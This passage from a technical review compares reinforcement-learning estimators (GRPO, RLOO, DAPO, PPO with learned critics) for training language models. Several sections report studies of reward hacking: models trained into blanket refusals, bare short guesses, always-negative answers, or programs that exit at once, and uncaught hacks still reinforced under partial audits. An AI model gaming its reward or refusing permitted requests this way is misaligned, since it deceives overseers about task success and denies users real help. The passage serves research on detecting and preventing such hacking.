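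Divergence is more informative when only the reward differs between runs. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two Qwen models on one mathematics reward at a time, for 300 GRPO steps each. Copies trained on an easily exploited reward, such as one for short answers, ended up 2.8 to 23 times as far from the starting model, per token, as copies trained on correctness. This comparison used the divergence above, which averages over the trained policy's own responses. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, did not reliably separate the rewards. It averages over the starting model's responses, which almost never contain a newly learned trick.

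The same distinction may explain GRPO's drift in the preference experiment. Hu and colleagues point out that the gradient of GRPO's drift penalty matches the second kind of divergence, which barely penalises new behaviour. If the policy has made a token 148 times as likely as the reference policy did, the log-ratio is 5, and GRPO's penalty opposes the change with a strength of $1 - e^{-5} = 0.99$ times its coefficient. REINFORCE++ subtracts its penalty from the reward, which gives a strength of 5 before normalisation. GRPO could therefore drift further even if its normalisation played no part. The two runs also differed in the number of responses per prompt, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

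### A reward for refusing everything

Yao and colleagues compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under a reward that they deliberately made easy to exploit. Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters received an image with a question, and were supposed to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The reward ignored the image and the risk:

- 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request".
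- 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot".
- −1 point for everything else.

Responses longer than 15 words lost half a point for every five additional words. Each algorithm trained on 500 examples with groups of eight.

A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, then judged responses to 500 test examples. Using the image, a risk label and a reference answer, it classified whether each response was reward hacking, such as a needless refusal. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% for GRPO and 67% to 68% for RLOO, depending on the size of the trained model. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with the smallest model to 48.5% and then 45.5% with the largest. The judge also compared each response with one from the same trained model before reinforcement learning. Even under GRPO, it rated 62% to 75% of the responses as worse.

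The policy that maximises this reward refuses everything, and the drift penalty is too weak to change that. Its coefficient was 0.04, so even if the starting model gave the refusal sentence a probability of $e^{-50}$, the penalty would be only 2 points, while the sentence earns 6 points more than an ordinary answer. Any algorithm that works will therefore end in complete refusal with enough training, and a comparison after a fixed amount of training mostly measures how quickly each algorithm gets there. With the smallest model, RLOO's reward rose fastest and GRPO's slowest. RLOO's nearly constant hacking rate might mean that it had already collapsed into refusal at every model size, since the judge doesn't count a correct refusal of a risky request as hacking. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether any of them hacks less.

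Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, while RLOO passes them on in full. The arithmetic partly supports this. If one response in a group of eight gets a reward of 5 and the others each get −1, RLOO gives that response an advantage of 6 and GRPO gives it 2.65. But the comparison depends on the scale of the rewards. If we divide every reward by 6, RLOO's advantage falls to 1 while GRPO's stays at 2.65.

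Normalisation changes how much weight each group gets relative to the others. Under GRPO, a group that contains the 5-point sentence counts for little more than a group whose responses differ slightly in length, which could slow the spread of the sentence. DAPO's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Its run shared GRPO's other settings, including division by the group's standard deviation, yet the smallest model hacked the reward as much under DAPO as under RLOO. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with model size to separate upper and lower clipping limits, but they list only one limit, 0.2.

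No run removed only the division from GRPO, and the RLOO run also moved the drift penalty into the reward. The gap between GRPO and RLOO is too large to come from the choice of the 500 test examples, but it could partly reflect variation between training runs, since Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs.

### A limit on false rewards and on penalties

There is an exact limit to how far one extreme reward can pull a normalised update. Let $e_i$ be response $i$'s reward minus the group mean, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator. The deviations add up to zero, so the others sum to $-e_i$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

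$$\begin{aligned}
e_i^2 = \Big(\sum_{j\neq i} e_j\Big)^2 &\le (G-1)\sum_{j\neq i} e_j^2 = (G-1)\big[(G-1)\,\sigma^2 - e_i^2\big] \\
\text{so}\quad \frac{|e_i|}{\sigma} &\le \frac{G-1}{\sqrt G}
\end{aligned}$$

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound, which is 2.47 for groups of eight. The limit of 2.65 given earlier applies when the standard deviation has $G$ in the denominator. If seven responses earn 0 and the eighth earns a false reward, its advantage is 2.47 whether that reward is 1 or 1,000.

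The bound limits penalties in the same way. This matters when a quick test scores every response and a slower check occasionally catches a hack. Suppose four of eight responses are hacks that pass the quick test and earn 1, and the other four fail and earn 0. The slower check catches one of the hacks, and the developer replaces its reward with a penalty. The table lists GRPO's advantages for three penalties.

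| Reward of the caught hack | Caught hack | Each uncaught hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.77 | 1.06 | −0.35 |
| −10 | −2.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| −100 | −2.47 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

A penalty of 100 lowers the caught hack's advantage barely more than a penalty of 10 does. It also gives the remaining responses almost the same advantage, so the update reinforces uncaught hacks and honest failures about equally. With plain centring, the caught hack's advantage would keep falling as the penalty grew, reaching −87.9 in the last row.

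Group normalisation undermines a standard statistical correction. If a developer can check only a tenth of the responses, making each correction to the reward ten times as large gives the right reward on average. With plain centring, the expected gradient is then the same as if the developer had checked every response. Group normalisation changes the expected gradient because it limits how large a penalty can be. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on a small model that had already begun to cheat on an arithmetic task. With enlarged penalties, hacking nearly disappeared in all three runs without group normalisation but persisted in the one run with it. When they used milder penalties and a different way of choosing which responses to check, training suppressed hacking with or without group normalisation.

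Group normalisation can therefore help when the false rewards are extreme, and do harm when the corrections are.

### When the reward model gets the sign wrong

Limiting the size of an advantage does not change its sign. If a reward model wrongly scores a response above the group average, the update makes that response more likely, whether or not the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation. One large error can also flip the signs of other responses' advantages. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but the reward model scores the worst one at 3.0. The group mean rises from 0.45 to 1.125, so the two best responses get negative advantages and the update reinforces only the worst one.

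Ono and colleagues assume that such sign errors often cause reward hacking, and try to identify the responses most at risk. A reward model typically converts a response into a vector of features $h$ and then computes the score $w \cdot h + b$. For centred rewards, the smallest change to $w$ that would flip the sign of response $i$'s advantage has length

$$\Delta_i = \frac{|\hat A_i|}{\|h_i - \bar h\|}$$

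where $\bar h$ is the average feature vector of the group. A response has a fragile sign if its advantage is small or if its features are far from those of the other responses. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_i$. Take two responses that both have an advantage of 1, with features at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. The values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −1, so the method can reverse an update as well as weaken it.

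On the summarisation task, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters trained with Dr. GRPO reached a peak win rate of 55.8% against human-written summaries, then fell to 21.0% by the end of training. With SignCert-PO, it ended at 60.0%. Win rates were computed with the larger reward model. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so severe reward hacking can occur without this normalisation.

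SignCert-PO did not help everywhere. On the same task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 66.9% with Dr. GRPO, 66.0% with SignCert-PO and 78.3% with BSPO, which keeps the policy close to familiar responses. With a very weak drift penalty, true quality collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the larger reward model's evaluations, but developers don't normally have access to the true reward.

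Periodically retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses worked nearly as well as reweighting the responses. In a single run by Ono and colleagues, retraining raised the Pythia model's final win rate under Dr. GRPO from 21.0% to 57.6%. Combining retraining with reweighting gave 62.3%.

### Random errors are not loopholes

A reward can contain many errors without leading to hacking. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed. In randomly chosen groups, they reversed every test result, swapping passes and failures. They then evaluated the models with the correct tests.

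Without errors, the average score was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and was 2 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

GRPO's advantages explain why training survives this. Reversing all the results changes each reward from $r$ to $1-r$, which flips the sign of every advantage in the group and leaves its size alone. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

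$$(1-q)\,\hat A + q\,(-\hat A) = (1-2q)\,\hat A$$

At $q = 0.2$, ignoring clipping and a small penalty for badly formatted answers, the update on average keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Errors that affect responses individually do more harm because they change the ranking within a group as well as the group's mean and standard deviation. With an error rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 when whole groups were reversed, 0.863 when individual programs were reversed, and 0.852 when individual tests were reversed. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

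Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy could not learn to trigger them. A better program still received a higher reward on average, so the best policy stayed the same. Reward hacking requires an error that a policy can repeat. If a checker always accepts one kind of wrong program, training reinforces that program as strongly as a correct one, even if such programs are so rare at first that the checker is right 99% of the time.

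The results with language models as judges fit this distinction. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge, which predicted the test results instead of running the tests, led to a peak score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. A 4-billion-parameter judge led to only 0.704. The smaller judge's errors may have been easier to exploit or just more frequent, and it's impossible to tell which from these single runs. The study doesn't compare estimators, so it can't show whether GRPO tolerates errors better than RLOO.

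### The same rewards under different estimators

*Multi-Reward Hacking* provides the most direct comparison. Li, Woo and colleagues used a correctness reward and a second reward that is much easier to earn, each either 0 or 1. In mathematics, the second reward was for an answer under 200 tokens or for a negative final answer. In programming, it was for finishing within 60 milliseconds or within 3 milliseconds, a limit no correct program could meet.

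They averaged the two rewards and trained with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately. They also trained with GRPO under a rule that gave the second reward only to correct responses. Under this rule, a wrong response earned 0, a correct one earned 0.5, and a correct one that also met the second goal earned 1. The table shows how often, in per cent, at least one of four responses from Qwen3-4B was correct.

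| Reward and estimator | Short answer | Negative answer | Within 60 ms | Within 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both, GRPO | 22.0 | 4.1 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Average of both, Dr. GRPO | 21.2 | 3.9 | 39.1 | 7.5 |
| Average of both, MO-GRPO | 21.7 | 2.1 | 37.2 | 12.3 |
| Second reward only if correct, GRPO | 58.1 | 63.2 | 59.5 | 58.5 |
| Correctness only, GRPO | 63.4 | 63.4 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

Changing the estimator moved the results by at most 5 points, while changing the reward rule moved them by 20 to 61. With the averaged rewards, the policies learned to write bare guesses about nine tokens long, to make nearly every final answer negative, or to write programs that exit at once.

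These policies were maximizing the averaged reward. A short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one, and the policy can produce it every time, so guessing is the better strategy on a hard problem. Li, Woo and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified model with three possible actions. Even the exact policy gradient, which has no estimation error, ended up at the action that reliably earns the easier reward. A better baseline can't fix this, because it only reduces noise in training toward the same goal.

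The estimator may matter more when the second reward has a small weight. Li, Woo and colleagues also tried weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model kept an accuracy of 61.6%, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 4.0%. If no response in a group is correct, GRPO's division enlarges the gap between rewards of 0 and 0.1, as it did with the small format reward in the Countdown experiments. Plain centring, as in Dr. GRPO, wouldn't enlarge the gap, but their main experiments used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights.

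The multimodal study suggests a larger role for the estimator. In separate GRPO runs, Yao and colleagues compared two more realistic rewards. One only checked whether the model refused risky requests and answered harmless ones. The other also rewarded words that matched a reference answer. Switching to the second lowered the hacking rate from 42.6% to 25.5% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 19.1% to 14.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding a bonus for naming objects in the image raised the rates to 27.7% and 17.2%, because a response could earn it without using the image properly. The gap between GRPO and RLOO under the refusal reward was as large as the smaller model's drop from 42.6% to 25.5%. But the refusal reward was designed to produce hacking as fast as possible, which probably exaggerates differences in speed.

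Three controlled comparisons are missing from these studies:

- **Preference training with only the divisor changed.** The runs would share the same prompts, group size and drift penalty, and would divide centred rewards by the group's standard deviation, the batch's or nothing. Judges whose scores play no part in training would compare the policies at equal reward. Several runs of each would show whether Hu and colleagues were right to blame group normalisation.
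- **The refusal reward on different scales.** Running GRPO and RLOO with the same rewards multiplied by different constants would separate the effect of normalisation from that of reward size.
- **A checker with a permanent fault.** If the checker always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, researchers could measure how quickly each estimator finds the fault, and how well occasional correct checks undo the damage.

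## When does a learned critic do better?

A learned critic does better when each update uses few responses, especially on long tasks, if the critic is accurate. With larger batches, GRPO performs as well and uses less compute. The main evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Other results from 2026 show that a badly trained critic can do worse than a group mean even when batches are small.

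### Why long tasks reopened the question

ReMax dropped the critic on the grounds that a language model finishes a response within seconds, so another sample is a quick way to estimate the expected reward. Agents that work over many turns are much slower. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed each attempt at a software problem up to 300 turns and one hour. *PEARL* (2026) reports that generating responses took 81.8% of the running time when a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters trained on such problems, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as training. When generation is this slow, it can be worth the extra computation to train a critic and learn more from each response.

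Groups also cause delays. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that while GRPO waits for a group's slowest response, training continues and the finished responses become outdated. With a critic, one response per prompt is enough, so each response can go into training as soon as it is complete.

### Alignment and noise

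Wei and colleagues judge a gradient estimate by its direction, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore its length. They describe each estimator by its alignment and its noise scale. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the estimator's average gradient $\mu$ and the true gradient $g$, so $c = 1$ means the two point the same way. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single response's estimate divided by $\|\mu\|^2$.

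For a batch of $B$ responses, the component of the estimate along $g$ averages $c\,\|\mu\|$. Noise makes the estimate longer, with a typical length of $\|\mu\|\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate cosine between the batch gradient and the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Larger batches shrink $\nu/B$, but the cosine can never rise above $c$. Plain centring has an alignment of 1, since including a response's own reward only shortens the gradient. PPO has a lower alignment if it relies on inaccurate predictions from its critic, but those predictions can also reduce noise. If PPO is lower on both counts and leads at small batch sizes, GRPO overtakes it at

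$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1}, \qquad k = \left(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\right)^2$$

As an example with made-up values, let PPO have $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$, and let GRPO have $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. Then $k = 1.5625$ and $B^* = (1{,}000 - 312.5)/0.5625 \approx 1{,}222$.

| Batch size | Cosine, PPO | Cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
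| 256 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1,222 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

A PPO variant that relied less on its critic might have $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 500$. GRPO would then need a batch size of about 4,100 to outperform it.

Wei and colleagues controlled this reliance through the parameter $\lambda$ of generalised advantage estimation, which they set to $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$ for a response of $H$ steps. This gives the observed reward a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage for any long response. That weight is 0.005% for $\alpha = 0.1$, 14% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 51% for $\alpha = 1.5$.

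An experiment tested this account by measuring gradients in two simulated control tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate each true gradient. In HalfCheetah, where the policy controls a running robot, the formula's predictions had a median error of 0.003. Every PPO variant had lower alignment than GRPO. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic usually reduced noise.

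### Results at different batch sizes

In the language-model experiments on mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In those on terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model ran commands over up to 64 turns, and hidden tests determined the reward. PPO used one response per prompt, while GRPO used groups of up to 16 with group normalisation. The table lists average test scores as percentages.

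| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
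| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. From 1,024 upwards, GRPO beat the PPO variant that relied most on its critic and tied with the other two, as the theory predicts. The smallest batches are an extreme test, because at a batch size of 4 GRPO had only two groups of two responses. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

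The mathematics results average three training runs and are fairly reliable. The terminal results come from a single run per setting, and their error margins reflect only variation across repeated evaluations of the same model. PPO outperformed GRPO in all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes, but those comparisons use only two GRPO runs.

Wei and colleagues also pretrained PPO's critics and gave them information hidden from the policy: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. In mathematics, removing the hidden information changed average test accuracy by no more than 0.3 points for the PPO variant with $\alpha = 1.5$. They report no such check for the terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest.

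### The effect of longer tasks

When the only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, there is a simple limit on the gradient's variance. The score vectors of different steps are uncorrelated, so the expected squared length of their sum is the sum of their expected squared lengths. If each of those is at most $C$, then without a baseline

$$V \le \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H} s_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,\|s_t\|^2 \le C H$$

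This is only an upper limit, but in HalfCheetah the measured variance was about 2% of it at 5, 25 and 200 steps, so the variance grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 at 5 steps to 4,032 at 200, so by the cosine formula, GRPO would need a batch 28 times as large at 200 steps as at 5 to get an equally accurate direction.

The training results followed the same pattern. In Pendulum, where the task is to swing up and balance a pole, the batch size at which GRPO overtook the PPO variant with $\alpha = 0.1$ rose from 4 with 5 steps to 256 with 25 steps and 65,536 with 200 steps. In HalfCheetah with 200 steps, the two variants with larger $\alpha$ still led at a batch size of 65,536. Comparing the two language-model settings doesn't isolate the effect of length, because they also differ in model, reward and training set-up.

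On the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of the variant with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that variant's lead over GRPO therefore seems to come from having a different baseline at each step.

*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of classical control, fits this account. It compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five tasks, with ten runs per configuration. PPO did much better on every task except CartPole, a short balancing task where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. Each update used data from only eight parallel copies of the environment, and a critic should help most when batches are small.

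The comparison disadvantaged GRPO in other ways too. It grouped episodes that ran at the same time rather than episodes with the same starting position, so the baseline could not adjust for different starting positions. PPO also discounted later rewards, while GRPO did not. In HalfCheetah, no critic-free method learned successfully until de Oliveira and colleagues added discounting.

### What the critic costs

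A critic can save more compute than it uses if it allows a smaller batch, which requires less generation. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ scored 33.8% at a batch size of 128, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed a batch size of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. Pretraining PPO's critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, which several runs can share. Even with all 50 included, PPO used less than half as much compute as GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, however, GRPO matched both PPO variants with 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with a batch size of 1,024 had the highest average score and used less compute than any run with a larger batch.

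These figures may understate how efficiently GRPO can use larger batches, because Wei and colleagues used the same policy learning rate at every batch size. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO needed 67% more responses to reach a target when they doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate. When they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, progress per response stayed about the same from 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch, with eight responses per prompt. With a retuned learning rate, GRPO might have scored higher than 32.9% in the same 342 GPU-hours.

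However, the estimates exclude idle time, which slows GRPO when response lengths vary. Bai and colleagues measured the wall-clock time of 500 training steps on eight GPUs, with 128 responses per step. Waiting for groups took more time than training a second network. In mathematics, GRPO took 36.4 hours with the faster of two ways to divide the GPUs, and a method with a critic and one response per prompt took 31.8. When the model could run Python code, the times were 39.6 and 35.5 hours.

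### How good the critic has to be

SAO, a method from Hou and colleagues, pretrains the critic on a lot of data, then updates it twice for every policy update and keeps its attention layers fixed for stability. Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with Python, using 128 responses per update. SAO reached 97.3% on AIME 2025 and 74.8% on the harder BeyondAIME, while GRPO with the same clipping reached 93.5% and 70.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%, a difference of 14 problems. The training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, also includes SAO.

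One response per prompt was not enough by itself. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards on each prompt, the model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, about the same as before reinforcement learning. (This average is simpler than Xu and Ding's running estimate.)

SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so Bai and colleagues reproduced the method without one, using a model with 4 billion parameters. They tracked the critic's explained variance, which compares its errors with the variation in the values it has to predict:

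$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target} - \text{prediction})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target})}$$

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0. When policy updates began, the critic scored about −3 in mathematics and −5 in tool use, so its predictions were much worse than a constant. In mathematics, GRPO led the critic-based method by 9.9 points after 100 steps and by 1.7 after 500. In tool use, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 steps, but the critic-based method led by 1.4 at the end. The final gaps are small for a test of 90 problems, so GRPO's early lead is the clearer result.

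Bai and colleagues then trained the policy with GRPO's advantages for about the first 140 steps, while the critic learned to predict centred rewards, and switched to the critic afterwards. This gave the best final averages, 67.0% in mathematics and 64.6% in tool use, compared with GRPO's 63.6% and 61.8%.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, combine the two baselines continuously instead of switching. For response $i$ at token $t$, their baseline is

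$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\,V(s_{i,t})$$

where $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is the leave-one-out baseline and $V$ the critic's prediction. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero and moves towards whatever value would have predicted earlier rewards best. Using only earlier batches to set $\rho$ keeps the baseline independent of the response it applies to. The mixture had higher training rewards than the critic alone on all four tasks, and did at least as well as the group mean on three of them.

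The fourth task was Sudoku, where the critic alone did clearly worse than the group mean even though each batch had only 64 responses. The critic had been pretrained for only 20 steps, and judging a half-filled grid requires solving much of the puzzle. When Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic the completed grid, it outperformed the group mean. This doesn't bias the gradient, because the solution is fixed before the policy generates anything. In a task about predicting what programs do, they instead gave the critic the other responses in the group and their rewards, and it again outperformed the group mean.

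Hidden information can also encourage overfitting. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a model on only 1,460 problems and gave the critic the reference answers. Accuracy on new problems rose faster than without the answers but started to fall sooner. With 40,300 training problems, the answers improved both training and test results.

The same study traces much of PPO's instability to common implementation choices. Most critics can predict any number, even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Limiting predictions to the possible range made training more stable. Normalising advantages across each batch was also harmful once the policy solved nearly every problem, as Liu, Liu and colleagues had found with easy problems.

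Qi and colleagues compared their improved critic with Dr. GRPO, using the same total number of responses for both. The critic did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about as well as Dr. GRPO with the other. The comparison doesn't account for the additional compute the critic uses.

These results are also relevant to the large comparison by Wei and colleagues, which normalised advantages over the batch in its PPO runs. A critic built with the newer recipe might still outperform GRPO at batch sizes where theirs only matched it.
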